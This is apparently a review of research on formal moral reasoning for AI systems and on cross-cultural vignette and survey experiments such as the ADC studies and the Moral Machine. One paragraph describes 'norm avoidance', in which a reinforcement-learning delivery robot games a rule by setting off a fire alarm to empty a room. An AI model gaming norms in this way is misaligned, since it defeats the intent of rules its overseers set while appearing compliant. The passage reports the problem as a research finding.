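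The result also depends on how the system compares sets of values. Under a "democratic" principle, one set is at least as good as a second if, for each value in the second, the first contains a value that ranks at least as high. With a complete ranking, this means comparing the highest value in each set. Legality ranks above responsibility, so the home calls the police. An "elitist" principle compares the lowest values instead. Health is the lowest value in both sets, so they tie.

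A community that ranked responsibility above legality would get the opposite verdict from the same norms and facts under the democratic principle. The ranking is therefore an obvious place for cultural differences to enter, but Liao and colleagues take it as given. They expect certification authorities to eventually supply such rankings, and suggest that users could set their own in less critical systems.

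A change in the facts can matter as much. If the home learned that the smoking was medical, E would disappear and D would defeat B. The only acceptable set would then be {A, C, D}, so the home would not call the police under any ranking of values.

The 2023 version replaces the ranking of values with up to four stages. The system first checks whether the stakeholders' separate conclusions conflict, then pools all their arguments, then lets norms from different stakeholders combine into new arguments. If a conflict remains, it applies rules for which stakeholder takes priority in which situation. The third stage could change the smart-home case, because the manufacturer also supplied the norm "We should obey the law", which could combine with the legal norms into a second argument for calling the police.

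Combining norms does not always resolve conflicts. In the 2023 paper's example of a smart speaker that has overheard a serious threat to society, this third stage only adds new ones. Priority rules then favour the law over the user and the manufacturer. The speaker must obey the law, comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, the European privacy law) and report the threat, but it rejects the user's demand for privacy.

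It seems odd to follow a privacy law while rejecting privacy. This happens because the list of conflicting statements treats obeying the law as incompatible with protecting privacy but compatible with complying with the GDPR. All the stakeholders share this list, so whoever writes it can influence the verdict before any argument begins.

### What a proof can establish

An accepted argument comes with a reason that people can contest. If the smart home calls the police, it can report that the law's argument defeated the parents' and the manufacturer's, and that the observation of recreational use defeated the child's. A parent who objects can challenge the observation, the legal norm or the ranking of values. A score of 3.5 can also be traced to the ratings and weights that produced it, but finding which of them is wrong takes more work.

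Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also propose using proofs to verify software built in other ways, including neural networks, by adding their conditions as a checking layer. This layer requires information about what the system intends and what it is forbidden to do. They imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one of them has learned to like killing dogs. Only the other car complies with the doctrine, even though their visible behaviour is the same.

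This is a serious obstacle for today's language models, whose intentions, if they have any, are hard to determine. The layer could query a model about its intentions, but it would then depend on an honest answer.

Other designs check only the action, not the intention behind it. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) describes one for AI agents, using a therapy chatbot as an example. A user writes that they are going to the park to hurt themselves and asks the chatbot not to intervene. One part of the system determines which kinds of response are morally permissible, and another, possibly a neural network, proposes making a phone call. A symbolic "guard" then checks that the call is a permissible kind of response before the chatbot makes it.

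In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) uses advisors like Jiminy to supervise an agent that learns by trial and error. The advisors determine which norms apply, and the agent learns to respect them while it pursues its task. Alcaraz also warns of "norm avoidance", in which the agent learns to game the norms. For example, a delivery robot that may not enter a room "while it is occupied" might learn to set off the fire alarm to empty the room. It could then enter without breaking the rule, and a proof that it had complied would be correct.

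A valid proof can still produce a wrong verdict if its premises are wrong or incomplete. In the double-effect program, an act passes the first condition unless the program can prove that it is forbidden, so an unwritten prohibition has no effect. The program also cannot represent uncertainty, so it treats it as certain that the person pushed will stop the trolley.

### Turning scenes into symbols

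Liao and colleagues simply assume that the smart home can turn sensor data into statements such as "a child is smoking marijuana".

The way programmers label the facts of a case can already contain the moral verdict. In *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017) criticize an earlier program that forbids intentional killing but relies on its programmers to label which acts are intentional killings, which leaves the program little to reason about. Their own framework separates the models of events and causes, which contain no ethics, from the models of what is good and what is right. A designer can replace one model and keep the others, for example to see how the verdicts change under a different list of rights. But someone still has to write that list and specify which events negate which rights.

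Language models might write some of these formal rules. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) explores whether they can turn legal provisions into formal obligations, permissions and prohibitions. Pardo, van der Torre and Yu, in *Advanced Intelligent Systems and Reasoning*, plan to use language models to translate stakeholders' informal norms into rules for a Jiminy advisor and to explain its decisions in plain language. This would let parents describe their house rules in their own words.

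*Consistency Is Not Validity*, a 2026 study, checked such translations automatically. A language model extracted moral dilemmas from four classic books and wrote each one as a premise P and two duties, D₁ and D₂. A solver, a program that tests whether logical statements can all be true together, then checked whether P was compatible with each duty alone but not with both together. Of 185 candidate dilemmas, 156 passed.

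The check shows that the formulas conflict, but not that they represent the story correctly. Suppose a character must neither lie to a friend nor reveal a secret. A careless translation could turn these duties into "tell" and "don't tell". Those formulas would pass the check, although the character could satisfy both of the original duties by changing the subject. Only a reader who knows the story would notice the mistake.

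Translating an answer into logic can also remove what made it informative. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) translates language models' moral answers into logic to look for contradictions. In one case, about honesty towards a mother with late-stage dementia, a model answered that the right choice depends on motives and consequences. The translation uses one symbol for the claim that the choice is morally correct and another for the claim that this is based on motives and consequences. These symbols are enough to check whether answers are consistent with each other, but they leave out which motives and consequences would make a lie acceptable.

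Specialists make translation errors too. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord explain their first condition as "not forbidden", but the formula they print has an extra negation. Under the usual definitions, it requires that nobody can prove the act is permitted, and a theorem prover would apply it as written.

Two cultures could share the double-effect conditions but forbid different acts, or share Jiminy's method of argument but rank values differently. But a designer who can choose the norms, conflicts and priorities can produce almost any verdict, as with adjustable weights, so a fair test needs new cases. The trolley simulations and the smart-home example don't attempt such a test, because the researchers wrote the rules themselves to illustrate a method. In a short summary of the Jiminy work, Liao, Pardo and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcomings of any such approach are still difficult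 to evaluate.

The test cases would also need to include machines. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite an experiment by Malle and colleagues in which people judged a dilemma differently depending on whether a human or a robot had to act. Rules that match people's judgments of one another might therefore be wrong for a robot.

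## Controlled experiments on which features change moral judgments

At least four studies have tested the ADC model with vignette experiments. Each story, like the school run, comes in up to eight versions. Participants rate how morally acceptable the person's behaviour was from 1 to 10. A feature's effect is the average rating when it is good minus the average when it is bad. Dubljević, one of the model's two originators, co-wrote all four studies, so none is an independent test.

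### A syphilis scare, a hijacking and a team meeting

The first direct test was *Deciphering moral intuition* (2018). The researchers drafted seven stories, but only two passed pretesting. In one, a man steps on a bloody needle and his doctor suspects syphilis. The man has been either loyal or unfaithful to his wife, and he either tells her what the doctor suspects or lies about it. Later he turns out to be healthy, or he is ill and his wife has the first symptoms. The researchers recruited 525 people through the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk, and each rated all eight versions. Telling the truth raised the rating by 4.4 points, loyalty by 1.9 and a good outcome by 0.5.

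People who see all eight versions may judge each one by contrast with the others, so a second experiment showed each of 786 new participants only one version. The deed again had the largest effect and the outcome had the smallest. The same participants also judged a high-stakes story, in which a jewel thief hijacks a small plane. A martial arts instructor on board wants either to protect innocent people or to keep the stolen jewels, and either calms the thief or cripples him with a blow to the neck. The pilot and the four passengers then survive or die. In this story, the outcome had the largest effect (2.9 points), followed by the deed (1.5) and the motive (0.5).

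*Cooperative behavior in the workplace* tested the model on 1,349 employed people in Germany, drawn from a nationwide panel recruited by random telephone sampling. In its story, Alexandra is either dedicated or lazy. She prepares for a team meeting by either reading the relevant documents or taking a small dose of the illegal drug speed, and her group's ideas turn out better or worse than other groups'. The deed had by far the largest effect, 3.1 points. Its Cohen's d, which divides the difference by the standard deviation of the ratings, was 1.17, and researchers conventionally call anything above 0.8 large. The outcome had a d of 0.42 and Alexandra's character only 0.16.

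These averages hide the fact that the effects of dedication and a good result depended on what Alexandra did. If she took speed, her dedication raised the rating by 0.03 points and a good result raised it by 0.14, and neither effect was distinguishable from zero. If she read the documents, the increases were 1.0 and 2.4 points. A sum with fixed weights cannot produce this pattern. It looks more like the result of a procedure that first checks whether the deed is forbidden and considers the other features only if it is not. But the hijacking story does not fit that procedure, because saving everyone raised the rating considerably even when the instructor had crippled the thief. A designer would still have to find out which deeds block the effects of other features.

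### The school run in text, on video and in a projection room

The 2025 study of philosophers, *Morality on the road*, used two stories about everyday driving. In the school-run story, stopping at the yellow light raised the rating by 2.5 points, being a caring parent by 2.4 and arriving on time by 1.4. The three features and the participants' moral outlook together explained about half the variation in ratings.

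In the other story, a man who has been either kind or hostile to a stray dog drives his disabled mother's cat to the animal hospital. He obeys or ignores a stop sign, and he delivers the cat safely or causes an accident. For this story, the same statistical model explained only about 8% of the variation and there was no significant effect overall, so the researchers repeated their tests on the school run alone. That is reasonable if the cat story was badly designed, but the 2025 support for the model then comes from a single traffic situation.

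In *Goodness behind a wheel* (2026), Cecchini and colleagues used slightly adapted versions of both stories. They contacted nearly 4,000 scholars who had submitted work to a bioethics journal. Of the 796 who took part, 457 remained after the researchers removed incomplete surveys, people who gave nearly the same answer throughout, and suspected bots. About half read the stories and the rest watched them as computer-generated video clips. In a separate study, 146 students without formal training in moral philosophy watched clips of five traffic stories on a 360-degree screen.

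The table below gives the effects in points on the ten-point scale. The German study's outcome effect is calculated from its Cohen's d because the published table seems to have swapped an average with a standard deviation.

| Study | Participants | Story | Agent | Deed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deciphering moral intuition* | 525 online workers | Syphilis | 1.9 | 4.4 | 0.5 |
| Same, second experiment | 786 online workers | Syphilis | 2.1 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
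| Same, second experiment | 786 online workers | Hijacking | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| *Cooperative behavior in the workplace* | 1,349 German employees | Team meeting | 0.5 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| *Morality on the road* | 274 philosophers | School run | 2.4 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Cecchini and colleagues, text | 231 ethicists | School run and cat | 1.1 | −1.4 | 2.0 |
| Same, video | 226 ethicists | School run and cat | 3.7 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
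| Same, 360-degree screen | 146 students | Five traffic stories | 3.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Across both formats, the ethicists' judgments depended most on the driver's character (d = 1.21), then on the outcome (0.53). The deed had almost no effect on average (0.07) because its effects in the two formats were opposite. Those who watched the clips preferred drivers who obeyed the rules, while those who read the stories preferred drivers who broke them. A designer who set the weights from the combined data would give the deed almost no weight, which would be wrong for both groups.

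The result for readers also contradicts the 2025 study, although the text and the kind of participant were very similar. Cecchini and colleagues say they have no compelling explanation, but suggest that readers may have seen the violations as minor or as justified by the circumstances. They report the effects for the two stories together, so the reversal may have come mainly from the cat story, which had already caused problems in the 2025 study.

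The students' results were closer to the model's predictions, since all three features had significant effects in the expected direction. The driver's character still had by far the largest effect, with a d of 1.16, compared with 0.31 for the deed and 0.26 for the outcome. The table uses the students' ratings of what was acceptable to them personally. Their ratings of what was acceptable for society were about half a point lower on average. Designers of a system meant to match people's judgments would have to choose between these two standards.

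These experiments do not support claims about different cultures. Cecchini and colleagues do not name their participants' countries, but they describe both samples as drawn mainly from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. The 2018 participants also came from a single Western country. The national setting changed only once in the series, to Germany, and the story changed too, so a difference in the weights could come from either.

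### Testing whether the features simply add up

If people add up the features, a good deed should be worth the same number of points whoever performs it. The average ratings of the school run in *Morality on the road* make it possible to check this:

| | Parent tries to beat the light | Parent stops |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive parent | 2.87 | 4.67 |
| Caring parent | 4.59 | 7.77 |

Starting from the worst case, stopping adds 1.80 points and being a caring parent adds 1.72. A sum therefore predicts the following rating for a caring parent who stops:

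2.87 + 1.80 + 1.72 = 6.39

The actual rating was 7.77, which is 1.38 points higher than adding the separate effects would predict. Stopping adds 3.18 points if the parent is caring, but only 1.80 if the parent is abusive. Arriving on time similarly adds 2.08 points for a caring parent and only 0.76 for an abusive one.

The rating scale might be partly responsible, since people who strongly condemn the worst case can't go below 1. The sum would be right if the worst case had averaged 1.49 instead of 2.87. The scale allows an average that low, but only if nearly everyone chose 1 or 2.

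The calculation above puts all of the error into one prediction. A sum fitted to all four averages would spread the error out, missing each average by only about 0.35 points, and would still rank the four cases correctly. Because these misses are small, the interaction between agent and deed accounts for only about 1% of the variation in ratings, even though it looks large in the table. In *Deciphering moral intuition*, adding every possible interaction raised the share of variation explained from 47% to 51% for the syphilis story and from 34% to 35% for the hijacking. A plain sum may therefore be good enough to rank options, but less reliable for a case close to the line between acceptable and unacceptable.

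Multiplication fits the school-run averages better. Stopping multiplies the abusive parent's rating by about 1.63, and the same factor predicts a rating of about 7.5 for the caring parent. Counting ratings from the bottom of the scale instead of from zero raises the prediction to about 8.0, which is also closer to the actual average than 6.39. This only weakly supports multiplicative formulas such as the one for dyadic morality, because the study measured none of that formula's inputs and many formulas can fit four numbers.

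The interactions also vary from story to story. A good agent and a good deed reinforced each other in the syphilis story, but not in the hijacking. In the hijacking, the combination of calming the thief and saving everyone raised the rating by about a point less than the sum of their separate effects. In Alexandra's case, a good deed and a good outcome reinforced each other strongly. So a designer can't fix the formula by adding the same product term for every story.

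One reason for such interactions is that people don't evaluate the components separately. In interviews before the 2018 study, the deed changed some participants' view of the agent. Once the loyal husband lied, they doubted him and suspected he had only lacked the opportunity to cheat. *Inferences about moral character moderate the impact of consequences on blame*, from outside the ADC group, found something similar. Participants inferred people's character from their choices, and in the first of two studies they rated those who chose well more than twice as kind as those who chose badly. As the title indicates, these inferences then influenced how much the consequences mattered for blame. A program that rates agent and deed independently would miss these effects.

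### Whether one set of weights can work everywhere

In 2025, the deed had the largest effect across both stories together, although its effect was almost equal to the agent's in the school run story alone. In 2026, the agent had the largest effect overall. These results don't necessarily rule out fixed weights, because in the ADC formula a feature's effect is its weight multiplied by the difference between the ratings of its good and bad versions. Suppose the agent and the deed both have a weight of 0.4. If people rate a caring parent 5 and an abusive one 1, the agent's effect is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If they rate stopping 4 and accelerating 3, the deed's effect is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, a quarter of the agent's.

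The choice of story details can therefore make a component look important. The 2026 clips began with scenes of cruelty to a child or a dog, and Cecchini and colleagues acknowledge that such strong portrayals may have exaggerated the influence of character. A merely impatient driver would probably have had a smaller effect. The weights could still be fixed if the ratings of the components explain the differences in effect size.

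A reversal is harder to explain, because a deed with a positive weight can have a negative effect only if people think that breaking the rule was the better deed. The ethicists who read the stories may have thought so. The mistake would then be in the ratings, because the researchers assumed that obeying a traffic rule always counts as good. A car programmed with the same assumption would calculate the wrong score even with perfect weights.

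Data from the 2018 study make it possible to roughly separate weights from ratings. In a pretest, members of philosophy networks rated how bad, wrong or unethical each component seemed. Dividing each component's effect by the difference between its two pretest ratings gives an approximate weight. By this measure, consequences have about 28% of the total weight in the syphilis story and about 60% in the hijacking. These figures are crude, since only about 50 to 60 people contributed to each comparison and the ratings were standardized separately for each component. Still, they suggest that when lives were at stake, people saw the consequences as more serious and also gave them more weight. A calculus could change the weights with the stakes, but someone would have to decide how to measure the stakes and where the change begins.

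### Do ethicists of different schools agree?

In NC State's *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions?* (2025), a press release about the study of philosophers, Dubljević said that utilitarians, deontologists and virtue ethicists "all reached the same conclusions" about driving, and inferred that the findings could be generalized and that the technique had great potential for training AI. If this is right, developers would not need to settle which moral theory is correct, because supporters of different theories would want cars to make the same decisions.

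The weights of the agent, deed and consequences did not differ significantly between the three schools. But a computer program sorted participants into these schools, rather than letting them choose, based on their answers to 11 questions about how much intentions, duties, happiness and similar things matter to them. Among philosophers in the 2018 pretest, scores on a longer version of this questionnaire correlated only moderately (between 0.40 and 0.48) with the theories they said they held.

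The clusters in *Morality on the road* do not correspond well to the three schools. The largest, with 159 people, is labelled virtue ethics, but its members agreed strongly with nearly everything. On the seven-point scale, they averaged 5.47 on the questions about duties, compared with 5.15 for the "deontologists", and 5.93 on the questions about consequences, compared with 5.53 for the "utilitarians". It would therefore not be surprising if they judged traffic situations much like the other two groups.

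The study's failure to find a difference in how much weight deontologists gave the deed is very weak evidence that there isn't one. The deontological cluster had only 37 people, fewer than five for each version of the school run. If their ratings varied as much as everyone else's, the margin of error for the deed's effect in this group is about plus or minus 1.5 points. The effect in the whole sample was 2.5 points, so deontologists could have given the deed 50% more weight without the study detecting it.

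The phrase "the same conclusions" also describes group averages better than individual philosophers, because the paper reports more variation within the groups than between them. Two deontologists could disagree sharply about the parent at the yellow light even if the average deontologist agreed with the average utilitarian. Agreement between the averages would help a designer who wanted to ignore moral theories, but it would not mean that philosophers had reached a consensus.

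The 2026 study had much better balanced groups, with 149 deontologists, 146 virtue ethicists and 142 consequentialists. It again found no significant differences in how they weighted the components, which is the best evidence so far for convergence. However, the three-theory model behind the questionnaire fitted the answers poorly. Cecchini and colleagues also report no test that could show positive evidence that the groups of ethicists weighted the components alike. They do report such a test for the students, a Bayesian comparison in which the data favoured a model without group differences by about 63 to 1.

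Students classed as deontologists rated drivers who broke the rules slightly higher than drivers who followed them, which seems to contradict both convergence and common sense. The study's design may explain this. The researchers left out the versions in which everything was good or everything was bad, so only one in three of the remaining rule-following versions had a good driver, compared with two in three of the rule-breaking versions. Since the driver's character changed ratings by about three points, this imbalance alone could lower the average for rule-following by about a point relative to rule-breaking.

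The lay participants in *Deciphering moral intuition* provide evidence against convergence. In the hijacking story, a good outcome added about 3.9 points for people whose preference for consequentialist ideas was one standard deviation above average, but only about 2.0 for those one standard deviation below. The researchers tested 18 such combinations of preference and component across the two stories and found three significant ones, when chance would produce about one. The hijacking result, however, is very unlikely to be due to chance. Moral outlook may make little difference at a yellow light but a large one when lives are at stake, and Cecchini and colleagues suggest that low stakes might explain the agreement in their study.

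In 2025, philosophers of all outlooks tended to prefer the parent who stopped. But in 2026, ethicists who read almost the same stories tended to prefer the driver who broke the rule, again with no significant difference between schools. A designer who relied on the agreement in the 2025 sample would therefore have programmed the opposite response to the same rule from one who relied on the 2026 sample.

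### Judging people, machines and programmers

All the drivers in these experiments were human. The results apply to self-driving cars only if people judge machines and human drivers by the same standards.

Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, ran an experiment with 1,002 US adults whose sex, age and ethnicity roughly matched the population's. Participants read about a runaway mine train that would kill the four miners on board unless someone diverted it onto a side rail, where it would kill one miner. Each participant judged whether one of four decisions was permissible and whether it should be done.

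| Decision | Permissible | Should be done |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman diverts the train | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| An advanced repair robot diverts it | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| The same robot, described as programmed by the company's engineers, diverts it | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers program the robot to divert it | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the repairman and the robot about equally. The 5.6-percentage-point gap in judgments of what each should do was not statistically significant (p = 0.143). But approval fell when the description mentioned the engineers, even though readers could have guessed that someone had programmed the robot.

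The fall in approval is clearest in comparison with the robot described without its programmers. When people were asked what should be done, approval was 10.4 points lower for the programmed robot (p = 0.008) and 13.4 points lower for the engineers (p = 0.001). Support for the engineers programming the diversion was also 7.8 points lower than support for the repairman carrying it out, but this difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.058). Chen and Xie made ten such comparisons, and only the 13.4-point difference would remain significant after a strict correction for that number. There is therefore fairly good evidence that people judge programming more strictly than a robot's own action, but only suggestive evidence that they judge it more strictly than a human's.

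A majority favoured diverting the train in all four cases, so a system could match the majority verdict without using the distinction. To match the share of people who approved, it would have to account for which decision they were judging, because that share varied by up to 13 percentage points.

Some of the answers also contradict standard deontic logic, in which whatever is obligatory must be permitted. Of the 1,002 participants, 89 said that the train should be diverted but that diverting it was impermissible. Chen and Xie suggest that in a tragic dilemma the duty to save lives may override the ban on killing without removing it. A logic that matched these participants' judgments would have to allow an act to be both obligatory and impermissible.

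Chen and Xie offer two explanations for the stricter view of programming. An engineer turns a tragic exception into a rule for every future case, which may seem worse than making one decision in an emergency. People may also object to letting a machine make such decisions at all. Participants' written answers give some support to the second explanation. A language model sorted the answers and found the objection that robots lack moral agency in 12.4% of those about the programmed robot and 7.6% of those about the robot alone. This analysis was exploratory, and the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

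Earlier studies give mixed results on whether people judge machines and humans differently. According to Chen and Xie's review, thirteen studies by Malle and colleagues found that people apply similar norms to humans and robots in trolley-style dilemmas, but blame humans less than robots for doing nothing. Chu and Liu found that when saving several people required using the victim as a means, fewer participants thought a human should do it than thought a robot should. Kneer and Viehoff found that in dilemmas over scarce resources, participants were more likely to want an AI than a human to put fairness ahead of the greatest total benefit. The doctrine of double effect and any weight on fairness may therefore need different settings for people and machines.

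Experiments in China also examined who should make the decision. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (Dong, You and Li, 2025) presented crashes in which either a human driver or an AI had to choose a victim. In the first experiment, with 254 participants, the choice was between one pedestrian and two. In the second, with 269, it was between a pedestrian and the driver. Participants generally preferred utilitarian decisions, but they also preferred to leave the decision to a human, so an AI might be unwelcome even if its verdicts matched theirs. These results can't be compared directly with the American ones to find a cultural difference, because the two teams asked about different dilemmas in different ways.

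Dong and colleagues also asked participants for ratings before and after they saw the outcome. In the second experiment, ratings of the human driver were more likely to fall than ratings of the AI. The timing matters for a calculus because a car has to act before the outcome is known. *Morality on the road* acknowledges that its participants knew how each trip ended, and that people tend to judge an unlucky driver as more reckless than a lucky one who took the same risk. Weights based on such ratings would include this reaction to luck. Asking people to judge a decision by its risks alone would avoid the problem.

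A developer who wants to match human intuitions therefore has to choose between judgments of how a person should act, how a machine should act and how an engineer should program it. The judgments about engineers seem especially relevant to a formal moral calculus, because its explicit weights and rules make the human choices behind it easy to see. Chen and Xie did not say whether their robot followed written rules or had learned from data, and they suggest that people may judge written rules more strictly. Their experiment also covered only one dilemma in one country.

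The largest effects in the ADC traffic experiments came from showing that a driver was cruel to a child or an animal, and a car has no such history. Cecchini and colleagues want to substitute driving style for character, but they varied the cruelty of human drivers and did not vary the driving style of cars. Their data therefore can't show how much weight to give a car's braking too late behind a cyclist.

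## Surveys of moral judgment across countries and small societies

Surveys in many countries can show whether people outside the West judge in the same way, which the experiments on the ADC model can't. For a formal moral calculus, the kind of difference these surveys find matters as much as its size.

People in two cultures may both blame pedestrians for crossing on a red light, but one culture much more than the other. This is a difference in weights, and one formula can serve both cultures with different settings. If people in one of the cultures ignore the red light when the pedestrian is a child, the cultures also differ in structure, because no choice of weights in a plain sum will reproduce that exception. A designer would have to add a term for the combination of a red light and a child, and estimate it from data in every culture.

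### Forty million decisions about crashes

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories through a game-like website. Awad and colleagues report over 2.3 million participants. Researchers have since fitted statistical models to the decisions and given the same dilemmas to language models.

In each dilemma, a self-driving car cannot avoid a crash, and the user chooses which of two groups it should kill. A group has one to five characters, drawn from 20 types that include children, doctors, homeless people, dogs and cats. A session has 13 dilemmas. One is entirely random, and the other 12 test species, number of characters, age, sex, fitness and social status, with two dilemmas for each. The program also randomly varies whether the car has to swerve to save a group, whether its members are passengers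 or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

The main measure, the average marginal component effect, is the difference that one feature makes to a group's chance of survival, averaged over everything else in the dilemmas. For age it is 0.49. Since one of the two groups always survives, this means users spared the young group about 74.5% of the time and the old group about 25.5%.

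Such an average can't be read directly as a weight in a calculus, because it would be the same if everyone spared the young three times out of four or if three-quarters of users always did and the rest never did. It also hides interactions between factors. Suppose crossing legally raises the chance of being spared by 0.3 for everyone in one country, but by 0.6 for adults and not at all for children in another. If half the dilemmas involve children, the average is 0.3 in both countries. The published averages can therefore reveal that countries weight factors differently, but they are poor at revealing differences in how those factors combine.

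The strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Users had a moderate preference for sparing pedestrians who crossed legally, and weak preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course. They also tended to spare women, fit people and people of high status. In an optional survey, 492,921 users gave their age, education, sex, income, and political and religious views, and none of these characteristics reversed a preference.

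Awad and colleagues then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by their nine average effects, and found three clusters.

| Cluster | Includes | How its preferences differ |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and much of Europe | Between the other two on age and social status |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia | Weaker preference for the young and for high status |
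| Southern | Latin America, France and some territories with French influence | Stronger preference for the young, high status, women and the fit; weaker preference for humans over pets |

These are differences in strength, which a designer could handle by changing the weights. The preferences for pedestrians and for people who cross legally were about equally strong in all three clusters. The clusters also look more distinct than they are because the researchers standardized each preference before grouping the countries, so a preference on which countries barely differed counted as much as one on which they differed widely.

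Some differences correlate with social conditions. In poorer countries with weaker institutions, users were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally, perhaps because people there see more rule-breaking go unpunished. In countries with greater economic inequality, users treated rich and poor characters more unequally. A car using weights from such a country would reproduce that unequal treatment, which the country's citizens may not want.

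The participants chose to take part, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as the final word. They are somewhat reassured that the clusters resemble known cultural groupings and that countries culturally closer to the United States gave answers more similar to its own (a correlation of 0.49 across 72 countries). This is good evidence that the differences between countries are not just noise. It doesn't show that the averages are right for any one country, because a sample of young internet users from every country could preserve those differences and still get every average wrong.

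### An option the Moral Machine left out

Users of the Moral Machine could not tell the car to ignore age or sex. Bigman and Gray (2020) added that option in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. Their main study had 2,352 participants from roughly representative samples in the US and the UK. About half had to choose which of two groups self-driving cars should save, and 87.7% of them chose women over men. The others could also choose to treat both groups equally, and 97.9% of them did so when the groups were men and women.

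Awad and colleagues objected to the wording in a published reply. The first two answers said that the car would kill one group, while the third said only that it would treat their lives equally. They argued that the third answer could just as accurately have said that the car would kill children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had partly dealt with this in a second study, in which the third answer mentioned killing. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% now wanted cars to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it. Awad and colleagues pointed out that support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points from the first study to the second on half of the questions.

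Awad and colleagues also published new data from the Moral Machine, in which 585,531 users used sliders after a session to show how much each of the nine features should matter, with the midpoint standing for equal treatment. The midpoint was the most common answer for sex, fitness and social status, although the same users' decisions had favoured characters of high status. For age, number of lives, species and crossing legally, most users wanted the car to favour one side. The sliders started from positions based on each user's earlier choices, which may have influenced the answers, but the pattern was the same among users who moved them.

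Under both methods, people want cars to ignore sex, fitness and status. The methods give different results for age, where about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equal treatment. A weighted sum can ignore a feature by giving it a weight of zero, but a designer who took the weights from the forced choices would build in preferences that many people reject when they can choose equal treatment. Some differences between the clusters may therefore be differences in bias rather than in what people want from a car. Bigman and Gray tested people in only two Western countries, so their results can't show whether this is true of the Eastern and Southern clusters.

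### Trolley cases in more than 40 countries

The Moral Machine website also offered three trolley cases, in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless a man sacrifices one person. These cases are more useful for studying the structure of moral judgment because they vary how the harm comes about rather than who suffers it. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analyses the answers of 70,000 people.

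| Case | How the five survive | Average acceptance across countries |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | The boxcar goes onto a side track, where it kills one person | 81% |
| Loop | The side track leads back to the five, but one person's body stops the boxcar | 72% |
| Footbridge | The man pushes a large person off a bridge into the boxcar's path | 51% |

In all 42 countries, acceptance was highest for Switch and lowest for Footbridge. This is the kind of evidence that would support Mikhail's theory of a universal moral grammar, but it only partly supports the doctrine of double effect, which treats Loop and Footbridge alike. Acceptance fell by only 9 points from Switch to Loop, and by another 21 points from Loop to Footbridge, where the man had to push someone. Loop is an imperfect test of the doctrine because many people find it hard to decide whether the death is intended.

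A calculus could rank the three cases correctly everywhere and still need a different threshold for each country, because countries that agree on the ranking can disagree on the verdicts. The double-effect program forbids the push outright, but acceptance averaged 51%, so most participants in at least some countries disagreed with it. Acceptance of sacrifice was much lower in China and Japan than in the United States. It also varied widely among Asian countries, so a single "Eastern" setting would suit few of them.

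Part of the variation may reflect concern for reputation. Across 23 countries, people were more willing to accept sacrifice where new relationships are easier to form, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.67 for the three cases. Awad and colleagues suggest that accepting sacrifice makes people look less trustworthy, which does more harm where friends are hard to replace. If so, weights fitted to these answers would partly reflect a social pressure that a self-driving car does not face.

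Of the roughly 20,000 participants who gave demographic information, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. Young graduates from different countries who visit the same website may resemble each other more than their compatriots do. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* adds that Awad and colleagues had no evidence for their suggestion that the shared ranking comes from basic mental processes rather than cultural norms.

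In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) recruited 27,502 people in 45 countries to test two explanations of the ranking, that people object to using a death as a means and that they object to physical force. Participants rated a sacrifice from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable). Ratings fell in the Eastern, Southern and Western clusters both when the death was a means, as double effect implies, and when the agent had to use physical force, as Greene's account predicts. A calculus that includes only one of these factors would leave out another that affects judgments in all three clusters.

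The study also tested whether the two features interact. The table shows how much further the rating fell when both were present than their separate effects would predict. The Bayes factor compares how well models with and without an interaction fit the data, and the researchers counted only values above 10 as strong evidence.

| Cluster | Participants in this test | Extra fall in points | Bayes factor |
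|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 2,971 | 1.23 | 150 billion |
| Southern | 690 | 1.00 | 9.4 |
| Eastern | 323 | −0.11 | 0.6 |

The Eastern result is unstable, so the data only tentatively suggest a structural difference, in which the formula needs an extra term in the West but not in the East. The researchers had planned for 1,800 participants in each cluster, and the Eastern result changed depending on whom they excluded. When they included people who already knew such dilemmas, the extra fall in the Eastern cluster grew to 0.85 points, though the evidence was still inconclusive. The evidence became strong when they excluded nobody. In a parallel set of dilemmas about a speedboat, only the Western cluster showed clear evidence of an interaction, perhaps because the stories confused more people elsewhere.

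The exclusions, which removed 81% of participants from the main analysis, are themselves a problem. Just over half of everyone recruited was already familiar with moral dilemmas. Bago and colleagues acknowledge that excluding these people may have removed the more educated participants, while the attention checks may have removed people who had trouble with the text.

Neither survey covered small-scale societies, where results vary. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, indigenous participants in the Yalimo valley in Papua were less inclined than Canadians to accept harm for the greater good. But *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of such harm among a horticultural population in Nicaragua. A designer therefore couldn't use one set of weights for all "traditional" societies.

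### When an accident is as bad as a crime

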